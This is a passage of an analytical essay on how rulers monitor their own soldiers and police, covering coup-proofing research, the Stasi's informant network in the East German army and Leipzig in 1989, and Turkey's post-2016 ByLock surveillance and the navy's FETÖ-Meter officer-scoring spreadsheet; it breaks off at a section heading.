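# Automated Surveillance and Human Informants in the Monitoring of Soldiers and Police

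## Why rulers watch their own soldiers and police

Governments watch their own soldiers and police. Elected governments look mainly for misconduct, while authoritarian rulers also look for disloyalty, because soldiers and police are the people best placed to remove them from power. For most of history, this work was done by secret police officers and the informants under them, who were members of a group secretly reporting on the others to a security service. Rulers can now also buy software that reads messages, tracks phones and scores behaviour. Whether that software can replace the human watchers depends on what they did, so this section starts with the ruler's problem before computers.

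A ruler cannot patrol a country or put down a riot by himself. He needs enforcers (soldiers, police officers and other agents who apply force or control for him), and he needs more of them than he can know or trust. *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria by the RAND analyst James Quinlivan, calculates how much of a security force a small trusted group can supply. The United States manages with slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 inhabitants, but a government that has to hold order by force may need as many as 20. The Alawites, the religious minority at the core of the Syrian regime, made up 12 percent of Syria's population. If every Alawite man between 20 and 39 had joined the security forces, the regime would have had 13.7 men per 1,000. Saddam Hussein's own tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, or one person per 1,000, including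 children and the elderly. A ruler therefore has to hire people from outside the group he trusts, and he has to worry about their loyalty.

### Coups, refusal and desertion

A ruler's most obvious worry is a coup, in which a small part of the state apparatus seizes control of the rest. Quinlivan counts fifty-five attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of which succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in a single year.

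Enforcers can also bring down a ruler by refusing to carry out a crackdown, as Greitens notes in *Dictators and their Secret Police*. Quinlivan distinguishes regular armies, which endanger a regime by acting against it, from security services, which can bring one down just by failing to do their job. Refusal is harder to detect in advance than a plot, because plotters have to talk to each other and so leave traces. A policeman can refuse to shoot into a crowd without accomplices or messages, and he may not know that he will refuse until somebody gives the order.

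Desertion is even less conspicuous. Quinlivan calls the disappearance of the regular police a sensitive indicator that an insurrection is about to succeed, and cites Trotsky, who noted it in St Petersburg in 1917. Groups can also desert together. During a standoff in Damascus in 1984, the sheikhs of one Alawite sect reportedly ordered their followers to quit their unit.

All of this is disloyalty, or working against the ruler. Shirking, or doing less work than ordered, is different and much more common. A tool that detects shirking may not detect disloyalty.

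### Coup-proofing and counterbalancing

Coup-proofing means taking measures that make it hard for the armed forces to overthrow a ruler. Quinlivan found the same five measures in all three countries he studied. The regime fills critical posts with members of the ruler's family, tribe or sect. It builds a second army beside the regular one. It sets up several security agencies that watch the military and one another, each with its own channel to the leadership. It trains regular officers well in technical skills, and it funds all of these measures.

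Training is on that list even though it might make an officer a better plotter. Quinlivan's explanation is that a skilled officer has a realistic idea of what a coup requires. If he may have to defeat a second army, he concludes that he needs many units on his side, and each added unit means more messages between conspirators and a greater chance that somebody exposes them.

The second army is an example of counterbalancing, or keeping several armed forces under separate commands so that each can check the others. Saudi Arabia recruited its National Guard from loyal tribes and placed the Guard's big garrisons between the capital and the regular army. Iraq had the Republican Guard, which grew from one brigade at the start of the war with Iran in 1980 to twenty-eight. The Iraqi chief of staff later said the Republican Guard was so separate from his command that it invaded Kuwait in 1990 without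 his knowledge.

Coup-proofing partly works. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), the political scientist Erica De Bruin summarises her book, which draws on data about security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. But counterbalancing also breeds resentment in the regular army, which can provoke new coup attempts, and it makes an attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) points out that setting up the rival force is itself risky, because the army may retaliate. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, reaches a gloomier conclusion. It finds that coup-proofing gives rulers more time in power, but the general risk of a coup stays high however long they last. These findings deserve more weight than the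 survival of Quinlivan's three regimes. De Bruin criticises many earlier studies for looking at rulers who had counterbalanced and stayed in power, which makes it hard to tell whether counterbalancing had kept them there.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about why counterbalancing works. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) describe it as a strategy for hindering coordination among plotters. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used statistical data and sixteen case studies and found that a rival force works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist the coup. If she is right, a ruler facing a coup depends much more on soldiers who have an interest in fighting for him than on plotters' difficulty in finding each other.

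Secret police inside the army have a different job, which is to find plots before they are carried out. Iraq's Military Security Service was independent of the other agencies and had 5,000 members, enough by Quinlivan's estimate to supply agents for every formation at every level of the military. Syria had separate services for military intelligence, air force intelligence and military security, besides several civilian ones. The Iraqi agencies also used cash, privileges and threats to recruit informers throughout the population, including in the supposedly loyal groups on which the regime most depended.

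Organizing security agencies to prevent a coup makes them worse at controlling popular unrest, a trade-off Greitens calls the coercive dilemma. Protection against a coup requires fragmented agencies with a narrow, socially exclusive membership. Control of unrest requires a single agency with members from across society, because such an agency learns far more about ordinary people. Each new dictator therefore has to choose which threat to put first. East Germany built one powerful secret police force, while Saddam Hussein kept several rival services with no authority to coordinate them.

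### Guards for the guards

Every measure on Quinlivan's list adds armed or well-informed people whom the ruler also has to worry about. In June 1973, for example, Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling Baath Party, attempted a coup. The plot was poorly organised and had little political support, but it nearly succeeded, which Quinlivan attributes to Kzar's position as the regime's sole security chief. Any report of the plot would presumably have gone to Kzar. Iraq's security agencies multiplied afterwards.

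Syria had the same trouble with its second army. President Hafez al-Asad had created the Defense Companies to guard against the regular military and put his brother Rifaat in command. By late 1983 the president was seriously ill and suspected that Rifaat meant to succeed him. Rifaat's four brigades were the largest force in Damascus, and the president had to bring up the Special Forces, the Republican Guard and part of an armoured division to oppose them. The two sides faced each other for over a month, until the brothers met in person and Rifaat backed down. The president later sent him abroad and cut back the Defense Companies.

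The economist Leonid Hurwicz, in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), his Nobel Prize lecture, set out the general form of the difficulty. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz follows the thought along. If the first guards need guarding, the ruler appoints second-level guards, who need guarding in their turn, and so on without end. As Hurwicz drily remarks, an infinity of guardians is not usually available. Letting one guard watch many people shortens the chain, but then the capacity for guarding may run out. (He did not think the case hopeless, and argued that the chain can stop, for instance where voters can throw out the people at the top.)

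The enforcer regress is the problem that whoever punishes disloyal soldiers and police is also an enforcer, whom somebody else must watch and punish. In a modern security state, watching and punishing are different jobs, often done in different buildings, but they are easy to confuse because the same man does both in Juvenal's story.

### Four steps, and the informant's share of them

*How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a framework by Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues for studying digital dictatorship, separates collecting information from processing it, and both from the measures a ruler then uses to change what people do. Dividing those measures into choosing a response and carrying it out gives four steps in monitoring: collecting, judging, deciding and acting. The framework includes elites as well as ordinary people among those a dictator wants to know about.

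Suppose a lieutenant complains at dinner that the president's nephew has been given command of the division. Somebody hears this and passes it on (collecting). Somebody works out whether the lieutenant was just grumbling or was sounding out his companions for a plot (judging). A superior chooses whether to ignore, transfer or arrest him (deciding). Men then go to his quarters and take him away (acting).

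An informant at that table collects the information and does much of the judging. He chooses what to report, and he can judge the remark by the lieutenant's tone of voice and by whether the lieutenant says such things every week. His handler in the security service does the rest of the judging by comparing his report with those from other people. The informant does not decide what happens to the lieutenant or make arrests, so even a perfect machine substitute for informants would leave deciding and acting to the people who already do them.

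### When the threat of punishment works

How much does that matter? Hurwicz offers a definition to build on. He imagines a "true game" in which people can break the rules as well as follow them, and he says that enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than following them. For an enforcer who is considering disloyalty, the simplest way to write this down uses four quantities. Detection, p, is the probability that someone notices the disloyal act or plan. Follow-through, q, is the probability that someone then acts on the finding and punishes the man. L is the size of the penalty, and g is what he would gain by being disloyal. He stays loyal if

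p × q × L > g

Suppose that g is 10 and L is 100. A ruler with a mediocre network of informants and a dependable military police might have p = 0.2 and q = 0.6. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12, which is more than 10, so the threat deters the enforcer. If the ruler instead has superb surveillance but the men who make arrests lose their nerve, p might be 0.9 and q 0.1. The expected penalty is then 9, so the threat fails and the ruler is worse off, even though detection is 4.5 times as likely.

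The same formula limits what any surveillance can do. Since p cannot exceed 1, the condition can hold only if q is greater than g divided by L, which here is 0.1. If q is exactly 0.1, even perfect detection raises the expected penalty only to 10, which equals the gain but does not exceed it. If q is lower, no improvement in detection is enough. Likewise, if p is 0.1 or less, even punishing everyone who is caught is not enough, which is why rulers spent so much on informants.

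A ruler could try to make up for a low q by raising L, but only up to a point. He can hardly do worse to a man than kill him and ruin his family, and colleagues may be less willing to report someone who faces that than someone who faces a transfer or a fine. He can also try to change g, as some of Quinlivan's measures do. High pay, privileges and complicity all give an enforcer more to lose by changing sides. Members of the Iraqi security services had taken part in so many of the regime's excesses that they could not expect to switch sides in a coup. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, a journalist reported that none of the defenders survived.

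These numbers are invented, and the model is crude. An officer acts on his beliefs about p and q, which may be far from the truth. L also falls to zero if the coup succeeds, since the plotters will not punish themselves. But the model does show that the regress lies mainly in q.

A captain ordered to arrest a lieutenant may gain by letting him go, either because the two are friends or because the lieutenant belongs to a plot that could be in power by morning. The captain therefore faces a condition of the same form, with his own p, q, L and g. His q is the chance that a major will punish him for disobeying, and the major is in the same position with respect to a colonel. The formula sets no end to this chain. Hurwicz adds that a person who normally obeys the rules may no longer gain by obeying if everyone else is breaking them. An officer who expects his colleagues to ignore orders has less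 reason to carry out his own, so q can fall for everyone at once even if the cameras and files are as good as before.

### The claim about software

*The Digital Dictators* (2020), a Foreign Affairs essay by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, makes the strongest claim that machines can take over surveillance from people. It compares digital surveillance with the work of the Stasi, East Germany's state security service, which had almost 100,000 employees and several times as many informants. Digital tools, they argue, let a regime use "far fewer resources" than the Stasi and still monitor more widely, because "no one has to pay a software program to monitor people's text messages". The Stasi had to train thousands of cadres and win their loyalty, which most dictatorships could never manage. Today, they write, an aspiring dictatorship can buy the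 technology and train a small group of officials to use it.

They wrote this about citizens. Their subject is mass protest, which they consider the main danger to modern autocracies: coups removed roughly a third of the 198 authoritarian regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, but only around nine percent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, when mass movements toppled twice as many. Their statistical evidence is about protest too, and it shows that autocracies which use digital repression face a lower risk of it. (The decline of the coup looked less settled soon afterwards. De Bruin lists attempts in six countries in 2021 alone.)

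The essay briefly discusses threats from inside the regime. It mentions coups and elite defections, and says that leaders can use digital tools to monitor government officials. But its example is that Beijing leaves citizens' posts about local corruption uncensored to learn how local officials are performing, which has more to do with shirking and graft than with treason. The essay never discusses monitoring soldiers or police, so applying its claim to them goes beyond what it argues.

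That step has some merit. Hurwicz worried that the capacity for guarding would run out. Software removes much of that worry, at least for watching, because one system can follow the lieutenant, the captain and the colonel at once. It might even raise q a little, since a captain has one less excuse for disobeying if he knows that the system has recorded the order he was given and will record whether he obeys it.

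However, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues themselves found that dictatorships that increase their digital repression tend to increase torture and killing as well, which suggests to them that digital tools do not replace the older methods. The tools help a regime choose whom to arrest. Police can arrest a suspected citizen, but when the suspect is a police officer, the ruler has to rely on another officer whose loyalty is also uncertain. The ruler must also trust the officials who run the software. There are fewer of them than the people the Stasi had to trust, but each sees far more. Iraq had left its security in the hands of one well-informed man, who attempted a coup in 1973.

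## East Germany: informants inside the armed forces

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues compare modern software with the Stasi, which watched East Germany's soldiers as well as its civilians. In 1989 roughly one in forty of the Stasi's full-time staff worked for Main Department I (Hauptabteilung I), the branch responsible for the National People's Army and the border troops. A digital system for watching soldiers would have to do the work of these officers and their informants.

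### Main Department I

According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of documents from the Stasi's archive, the department was set up in December 1951. When the government founded the National People's Army in 1956, the department reorganized to match the army's structure, and each of its units took the designation of the troops it watched. Inside the army, the department was called Administration 2000 and its staff were called liaison officers. The army command had no authority over them and no right to know what they did. The head of the department reported to a deputy minister of the Stasi, who in the last years was Gerhard Neiber.

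| Main Department I | Year | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and civilian employees it was responsible for | 1986 | just under 300,000 |
| Posts | 1989 | 2,223 |
| Informants | 1987 | 22,585 |
| Operational person checks (preliminary inquiries) | 1988 | 312 |
| Operational cases (full inquiries) | 1988 | 59 |

The figures come from different years, but they are close enough in time for a rough estimate of one informant for every 13 people watched, compared with one for every 89 citizens in the country as a whole. The density in the barracks was somewhat lower, because some of the department's informants were neither soldiers nor civilian employees. Half of the department's posts were for officers who handled informants, so each handler had about 20 informants on average.

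The national total is less settled. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported a new count by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who put the number of informants in 1989 at 189,000, compared with earlier estimates of 174,000. About 173,000 of the 189,000 worked for the Stasi's counter-intelligence units and almost 15,000 for its foreign intelligence service. The earlier estimates may have left out the foreign intelligence informants, which would explain much of the gap.

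Across East Germany, most informants cooperated out of conviction. Fewer did so for money, and fewer still because of blackmail. More than half belonged to the SED, the ruling communist party, and informants typically worked for the Stasi for six to ten years or longer. Handlers in the army could not count on such long service. After the government introduced conscription in 1962, many soldiers served for only 18 months, so a private who agreed to inform would soon go home and his handler would need another. The Stasi was especially worried about the border troops, since they might want to cross the frontier they guarded. It vetted them and placed informants among them.

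Some of the department's work had little to do with loyalty. Otto Wenzel's *Die Grenztruppen der DDR und die Schleusungen des MfS* describes the department's role in smuggling agents across the border into West Germany. The department also had its own armed squads. In April 1976 one of them shot dead Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner who had come back from the West to dismantle one of the automatic guns on the border fence.

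### From a report to an arrest

From 1976 the Stasi had a written procedure for its larger inquiries, Directive 1/76, which the Stasi-Mediathek summarises. An operational case usually began with a hint that somebody had broken the criminal law. In the armed forces, this might be an informant's report that a sergeant was talking about going West. Officers then asked about the suspect's family, friends and colleagues, gathered more information, and drew up a plan of measures. The plan could include *Zersetzung* (roughly "decomposition"), covert steps to unsettle an opponent of the regime.

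If the case led to criminal proceedings, the Stasi's investigators in Main Department IX became involved. The department had 489 staff at the end of 1988 and, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, a section for military offences. Another branch of the Stasi made arrests, and yet another ran the detention centres. Different people collected the information, judged it and acted on it, but they all belonged to the same ministry. The regime therefore did not have to ask a captain to arrest his own lieutenant. This did not end the enforcer regress, because somebody had to watch the Stasi. Main Department IX also had a section for offences by the Stasi's own staff, and the chain of oversight ended with the minister, Erich Mielke, and the party leaders above him.

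Very few reports led to a formal inquiry. In 1988 the department had 371 inquiries of both kinds, or one for every 800 people it watched and one for every 60 informants. The low number might mean the soldiers were loyal or the network frightened them. Either way, most of what informants passed on must have been too ordinary to justify opening a file.

### What informants supplied beyond facts

Some of what a security service wants to know about soldiers is in routine records. A weekly Stasi report from autumn 1989, reproduced by the Stasi-Mediathek, lists individual desertions from the armed forces. A 20-year-old NCO from the military district command in Leipzig had used an approved holiday in Bulgaria to travel through Hungary and Austria to West Germany. A 19-year-old petty officer had not come back from leave. A travel permit and a roll call were enough to discover these absences without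 an informant, but only after the men had gone.

Informants could report what soldiers were thinking while the soldiers were still in barracks. The Stasi-Mediathek's *Stimmungs- und Meinungsbild unter Angehörigen und Zivilbeschäftigten der NVA und der GT/DDR*, for example, describes mood and opinion in the army and the border troops. Main Department I compiled it from informants' accounts on 10 October 1989, after a week in which the army had helped the police against demonstrators in Dresden. Soldiers doubted that army units should be used in this way and thought somebody should talk to peaceful demonstrators. These views were strongest among those who had been in Dresden, including some commanders. They called the official media "irresponsible" and "ignorant", and many said the country needed changes.

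Soldiers were unlikely to put such opinions in a letter or say them on a military telephone. An informant heard them in the canteen, from people who thought they were among friends. The Stasi could also ask him to go back and find out more, which it could not do with a record.

Third, the network created distrust. Suppose one soldier in 13 informs and a plotter needs ten men. If he picks them at random, the chance that none is an informant is (12/13)¹⁰, or about 45 percent. With 20 men it falls to 20 percent. Even if the real density was half as high, he would have only about a two-in-three chance of recruiting ten men without including an informant. A real plotter would choose friends, but informants have friends too, and he has no way to check whether a friend informs. This is one reason Quinlivan's trained officer worries about every unit he has to add.

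The belief that informants are present can have much of the same effect as actual informants. Students in communist Czechoslovakia generally believed that one in five fellow students worked for the secret police, and they watched what they said whether or not the figure was right. This distrust makes it harder for soldiers to plot together, but not for a soldier to decide privately to refuse an order.

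### What the network cost

Few informants worked for money, so their pay was probably a small part of the cost. Officers' time was a larger part. Main Department I had around 1,100 posts for handlers, one for every 270 people it watched, and these covered only the collection and initial assessment of reports.

Keeping informants secret from one another made extra work for the Stasi. According to *The Stasi Files Unveiled*, informants in churches, cultural circles and opposition groups, where the Stasi concentrated them, usually did not know of each other. They often reported on one another as much as on the real targets, and officers sometimes struggled to keep them from discovering each other. The army's network was probably vulnerable to the same waste. Handlers could use the overlap to check one informant against another, but this meant using some informants to watch others.

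The reports were also open to distortion. Informants with nothing to tell still have to satisfy their handlers, and handlers have superiors who expect results, so both have a reason to pad their reports. Officers higher up were tempted to leave out bad news. In *Von der Ohnmacht des Volkes zur Resignation der Mächtigen* (2004), the historian Walter Süß recounts a meeting on 31 August 1989 at which Mielke asked the heads of the Stasi's districts how things stood. One after another told him that everything was under control. The chief from Gera agreed that his district was stable but mentioned that the flight of East Germans through Hungary was making even loyal people think. Mielke asked him whether "17 June" would break out tomorrow, meaning the uprising that Soviet troops had put down in 1953. The chief hastily assured him that it would not, since preventing that was what the Stasi was there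 for. After that, only the chief from Leipzig spoke of growing protest.

### Autumn 1989: what the Stasi knew

The Leipzig chief was right. On 2 October up to 20,000 people marched around the city centre, according to *October 2, 1989*, a page by the city's Stasi museum, Runde Ecke. The crowd pushed through a first police line, but further on police with helmets, shields, batons and dogs used the most brutal force yet used in Leipzig. The local Stasi chief, Manfred Hummitzsch, reported on the evening to Neiber in a coded telegram, which the Stasi-Mediathek has published. In Dresden, the police arrested more than 1,300 people in clashes that began on 3 October, after the government closed the border with Czechoslovakia.

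The Stasi therefore knew about the unrest, although its headquarters did not always give it priority. A central evaluation group briefed the minister and the party leaders, a task dating from 1953, when the uprising surprised the Stasi. The group's weekly overview of 9 October 1989 consisted mostly of statistics on emigration (Stasi-Mediathek, *Wochenübersicht Nr. 41/89 vom 9. Oktober 1989*). The forecasts for that evening's march in Leipzig were also too low. The Stasi expected 30,000 people and the police planned for up to 50,000 (Rappler, 2014), but the Stasi later counted 70,000 (Stasi-Mediathek, the following week's overview).

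The leadership had less information about the reliability of the forces. Main Department I's report on doubts in the army is dated 10 October, one day too late to affect the decisions in Leipzig. It also concerned soldiers, whereas much of the force on the streets that night came from the police and the factory militias (part-time units of armed workers). Main Department I had not been responsible for the riot police since 1961.

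### Leipzig on 9 October

On 8 October the party leader, Erich Honecker, telegraphed his district secretaries that he expected more riots and that they were "to be prevented from the outset". Mielke put the whole Stasi on alert, told his officers to carry their weapons at all times and wanted reserves ready for "offensive measures". The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle describes the Leipzig police chief Gerhard Straßenburg's plan in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*. About 8,000 men from the police, the Stasi, the militias and the army were to stop any crowd from forming. If a march formed anyway, they were to split it, surround the parts and arrest the ringleaders. Another 5,000 party members and state employees were to argue with the demonstrators. Many citizens feared a massacre because the leadership had welcomed the crushing of the student protests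 in Beijing that June, according to BStU's *Überall kocht und brodelt es*.

The Interior Ministry in Berlin watched the city centre on a live television link without sound. It seemed to the officials there that tens of thousands of people had arrived from all directions within a quarter of an hour. More than 70,000 people began marching between 6.15 and 6.30 p.m. At 6.35 p.m. Straßenburg obtained a decision from the interior minister, Friedrich Dickel, that the forces should protect themselves and not attack. The police had rehearsed the operation only the day before, but the ministry's chief of staff now saw no way to push such a large crowd off the ring road.

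Helmut Hackenberg, who headed the party's emergency command in Leipzig, then ordered the forces to take no action unless demonstrators attacked them or public buildings. He telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, to ask whether they should still break up the march at the main railway station, as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the march had passed the station.

Accounts differ on who made the decision. In Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, Straßenburg suggests a retreat, nobody can reach Honecker by telephone, and Hackenberg revokes the order on his own. In Hertle's version, Dickel speaks first. Krenz later claimed that he had given the order not to intervene, which is hard to reconcile with his late call. In every version except Krenz's, the party's most senior leaders took no part in the decision while it still mattered.

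### Did the enforcers fail, or their leaders?

One reading of that evening is that the regime could no longer rely on its own men to carry out orders, and there is real evidence for this. Only one of the militia battalions called up in Leipzig appeared at full strength. Five militia companies had between 40 and 58 percent of their men, and Hertle writes that half of the militiamen had stayed at home or changed sides. The next day the political department of the Leipzig police reported that many officers thought police methods could no longer cope with the situation (the source of Hertle's title). Some riot policemen in Leipzig and Berlin had refused to beat demonstrators.

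In October 1989 the opposition paper telegraph (1989) reported that the fate of those who refused was still unclear, and mentioned an unconfirmed claim that at least a whole company had been convicted. If the claim was true, the regime could still punish disobedient policemen then. Punishing half of a militia would have been much harder, because the men available to do it came from the same forces and had seen the same crowds.

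Nobody tested the police on 9 October, which weakens this reading. They had beaten marchers in Leipzig a week earlier, and this time they stood ready at the station but never received an order to charge. The army was not tested either. Klein, in *Die nationale Volksarmee der DDR in der friedlichen Revolution im Herbst 1989*, gives it credit because none of its members turned their weapons on the people that autumn. But the leadership kept the army in the background in Leipzig, so its soldiers did not have to choose whether to do so. The absence of the militiamen shows that many part-timers would not take part, but it is weaker evidence about the full-time forces.

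The other reading is that the leadership never gave a clear order. Süß supports a version of this. He considers the party's decisions, and its failures to decide, the most important reason the security forces held back that autumn. On paper, the regime was much stronger than in 1953. The army, the Interior Ministry and the Stasi together had about 400,000 full-time members, and the militias had another 200,000. But the leaders could expect hardly any support for a crackdown within the Soviet bloc, and they were heavily in debt to the West, which might respond with sanctions. They had also signed international commitments on human rights, and they worried that violence would drive their own supporters and the silent majority over to the opposition. Many officials no longer believed in the system. Even members of the security forces felt torn, because the demonstrators wanted the kind of reforms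 Mikhail Gorbachev was carrying out in Moscow.

Honecker's telegram was clear, and the police had a detailed plan for breaking up a march. Wolfgang Schneider, an eyewitness, writes in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* that it was still unclear whether there had been a special order to shoot, but the forces did not need one to charge with batons. But no leader would confirm the plan once it meant attacking 70,000 people. Hertle judges that the unexpected size of the crowd broke the will to carry out the order.

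The second reading, amended in this way, fits Leipzig better. Of the four steps, the regime failed at deciding, before anyone could find out whether the men would act. But the two readings are connected. A commander who has just seen his militia companies arrive half empty has good reason not to give an order that his other men might refuse, so doubts about whether men will obey can stop a decision without a single act of disobedience. Better surveillance would have helped little, because the ministry was already watching the crowd grow on a screen and had plenty of evidence that it faced a crisis. Russia's leaders similarly had warning of the Wagner mutiny in 2023 but did not act on it beforehand.

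Even after four decades of informants' reports, the Stasi had not given the regime an accurate picture of its opponents. On 21 October Dickel told his district police chiefs that he would like to beat up "these scoundrels", but that they must show restraint and avoid provocations. He described the opposition as a well-led organisation with a unified strategy and its own intelligence system, and he thought it was starting to arm itself. Süß considers this a gross overestimate that made the police more cautious. The Stasi also tended to see conspiracies, though it did not go quite as far as Dickel.

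By then Stasi employees had doubts too. On 6 November the Stasi sent Krenz, who had replaced Honecker as party leader, a blunt secret report on the public mood. The Bundesarchiv's edition of these reports shows that since September they had described the regime's supporters, including many party members, as turning against the leadership. In the district of Erfurt, according to Stein, Stasi employees began to hold discussions and make their own demands, and former officers said that from mid-November they no longer thought the ministry could act. On 4 December demonstrators occupied dozens of Stasi offices across the country, usually after negotiating entry through a public prosecutor.

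## Turkey: scoring officers from records and call data

After a failed coup in 2016, the Turkish navy set up an office to find disloyal officers, mainly by using records the state already held, such as bank accounts, phone logs, exam marks and marriage dates. Its staff entered these in a spreadsheet that scored each officer. The Stasi, by contrast, had watched East Germany's soldiers mainly through informants. Turkey's intelligence service had learned of the coup itself from a human source, a pilot whom the plotters had tried to recruit.

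### The coup attempt and Major O.K.

On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Soldiers occupied the bridges over the Bosphorus, bombed the parliament and detained many senior officers. Erdoğan appeared on television by video call and urged his supporters into the streets, and the attempt soon collapsed. Turkut and Yıldız (2021), in *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey’s post-coup crackdown*, put the toll at 246 dead and 2,194 wounded. The government blames followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim preacher in the United States who was Erdoğan's ally until they fell out in 2013. Officials call his movement FETÖ, short for Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation. The movement denies any part in the coup. By the military's count, 8,651 soldiers took part, about 1.5 percent of its personnel.

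At about 2.20 that afternoon, a pilot whom the Turkish press calls Major O.K. had arrived at the headquarters of MİT, the national intelligence service. According to his statement in Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish major says he notified intelligence agency of possible coup attempt*, another major, Deniz Aldemir, had talked to him in a car after telling him to switch off his phone and turning up the radio. Aldemir said he knew that O.K. belonged to the movement, and that a helicopter would be used that night to seize MİT's chief, Hakan Fidan. O.K. also testified that Aldemir expected a lot of bloodshed, according to Daily Sabah's *No charges for officer who said coup is coming* (2018). Cumhuriyet's *The enigma of the coup tip-off officer* reports that O.K. got away from his unit by saying he was tired and needed a shower.

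When MİT's officers asked the major what it all meant, he told them it could be "a big activity, even a coup attempt", according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Security footage confirms major’s testimony that he notified MİT of coup attempt*. The centre, an exile group critical of the government, reports that camera footage supports his account of the timing. He also said that MİT sent him back to his unit wearing a wire. Hürriyet Daily News' *New details on tipoff to MİT on July 15* reports that about an hour and a half passed between the start of his interview and MİT's message to the General Staff.

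Some reports treat O.K.'s tip as the only timely warning, which is harder to establish. Al-Monitor (2016) wrote that MİT had received raw intelligence about possible coups before, so the service had other sources. A report on a Turkish Foreign Ministry website says MİT officials noticed unusual activity in the army at around 4 p.m. But MİT passed O.K.'s information to the General Staff at about the same time, so the report may well describe the same tip. MİT may also have already known O.K. An early account, Hürriyet Daily News' *Major who notified intel agency about coup attempt suspended*, gives his initials as H.A. and says he had contacts with MİT through special forces operations and events in Syria. The warning MİT acted on that afternoon seems to have come from a person, not from intercepted messages.

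The warning did not stop the coup. According to the Foreign Ministry site, the plotters had planned to start at 3 a.m. but brought the start forward to about 10 p.m. because rumours of a coup were circulating. The earlier start probably hurt them, since people were still awake when Erdoğan asked them to come out.

### ByLock and a leaked list

MİT had been watching the movement electronically for much longer. The account in *Turkish intelligence unveils secret codes used before coup attempt* (Yetkin, 2016) comes from anonymous intelligence sources. MİT noticed that Gülenists had stopped phoning and texting each other, and looked for what they were using instead. It found a messaging app called ByLock on the phones of many people arrested over links to the movement. ByLock users could not search for each other by name and had to know each other's numerical code. MİT hacked the app's server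 in Lithuania and copied the details of 215,920 registered users. By May 2016 it had identified around 40,000 of them by name, including 600 military officers.

This told MİT a good deal about who belonged to the network, but not the date of the coup. The network seems to have realised that somebody had broken into the server, and moved to another app, Eagle, whose codes MİT had not cracked by 15 July. MİT would not have heard the conversation in Aldemir's car in any case, because he had made O.K. switch off his phone.

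The list also leaked. An engineer in police intelligence who worked for the Gülenists obtained it and passed it to his superior, who was allegedly in the network too. According to Yetkin, the Gülenists then believed that the 600 officers would lose their posts at the Supreme Military Council, the body that decides on promotions and dismissals, at the end of July. Analysts think the plotters may have brought the coup forward so as to act before this happened. (This would be a matter of weeks or longer, on top of the change of hour on the night itself.)

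If that is right, better surveillance helped to provoke the coup. The condition for loyalty, p × q × L > g, assumes that an officer can avoid the penalty L by staying loyal. But an officer who knows that he is on a list and will lose his career anyway has much less to lose by joining a plot, though he still risks prison or death if it fails. The case also shows how a digital system can depend on a few trusted people, since one engineer in another agency leaked what MİT's hackers had obtained.

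### How the FETÖ-Meter worked

After the coup, the navy tried to find what officials call "crypto" Gülenists, officers who hid their membership. Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, then head of the navy's personnel department, designed a Microsoft Excel tool for this that became known as the FETÖ-Meter. A unit in his department, the Office of Judicial Proceedings and Administrative Action, began running it on 11 September 2016.

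The unit started by gathering data, which Yaycı said was easy because a written request to the relevant institution was enough. The state news agency Anadolu reported that data came from sixteen ministries and twenty-five other public bodies. The data included nineteen million lines of banking records, which the unit used to check ten thousand military personnel for accounts at Bank Asya, a bank linked to the movement, and for payments to organisations the government had closed. The unit also processed call and internet records for about a million mobile numbers. Turkut and Yıldız found no law that allowed any of this, and the unit relied on an order from the commander of the navy.

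Its staff then compared each officer with a list of criteria. Yaycı put the number at 97 main criteria and about 290 sub-criteria. Anadolu reported 70 and 249, and the version that the pro-government journalist Nedim Şener published in 2018 had 58 and over 200, so the list may have grown over time. Yaycı confirmed that Şener's version was authentic. Each criterion carries a number of points, or a range from which somebody has to choose:

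| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Using or downloading ByLock | 4.000 |
| Donating to an organisation closed by emergency decree | 3.000 |
| Conduct during the coup attempt, from suspicion to direct participation | 1.800–3.000 |
| Reports by MİT, the police or financial investigators | 0.100–3.000 |
| A relative who used or downloaded ByLock | 0.500–2.000 |
| A deposit account at Bank Asya | 0.050–2.000 |
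| Fluctuating marks in foreign-language exams | 0.800–1.500 |
| High evaluation scores from superiors | 0.200–0.600 |
| Divorce in 2015 or 2016 | 0.150 |
| Marriage after a very short engagement or none | 0.050 |
| A denunciation through official channels | 0.010 |

The total put the officer in one of four categories. Below 1 point, the navy was to monitor him. From 1 to 1.999, it was to investigate him thoroughly, and from 2 to 2.999, to suspend or dismiss him. At 3 or more, it had to dismiss him. Yaycı said the maximum score was ten. According to Şener, it was almost impossible to score zero, and an officer who did could still be investigated.

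Some of these weights are odd. Downloading a messaging app adds more to an officer's score than taking a direct part in the coup. A denunciation by someone who knows him, the kind of source the Stasi's handlers relied on, comes last in the table and adds one four-hundredth as many points as a download. A formal intelligence report, however, can add up to 3 points.

Professional success also raises an officer's score. An officer with no link to Gülen can get points for high marks at graduation (up to 0.2), early promotion (0.3), excellent reports from his superiors (0.6), study at the academy for general staff officers (0.7) and a NATO post (0.3). If the points simply add up, he can reach 2.1, enough for dismissal. With the lowest value in each range, he gets 0.65 and the navy only monitors him, so whoever chooses the values decides whether he keeps his job.

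### The government's case

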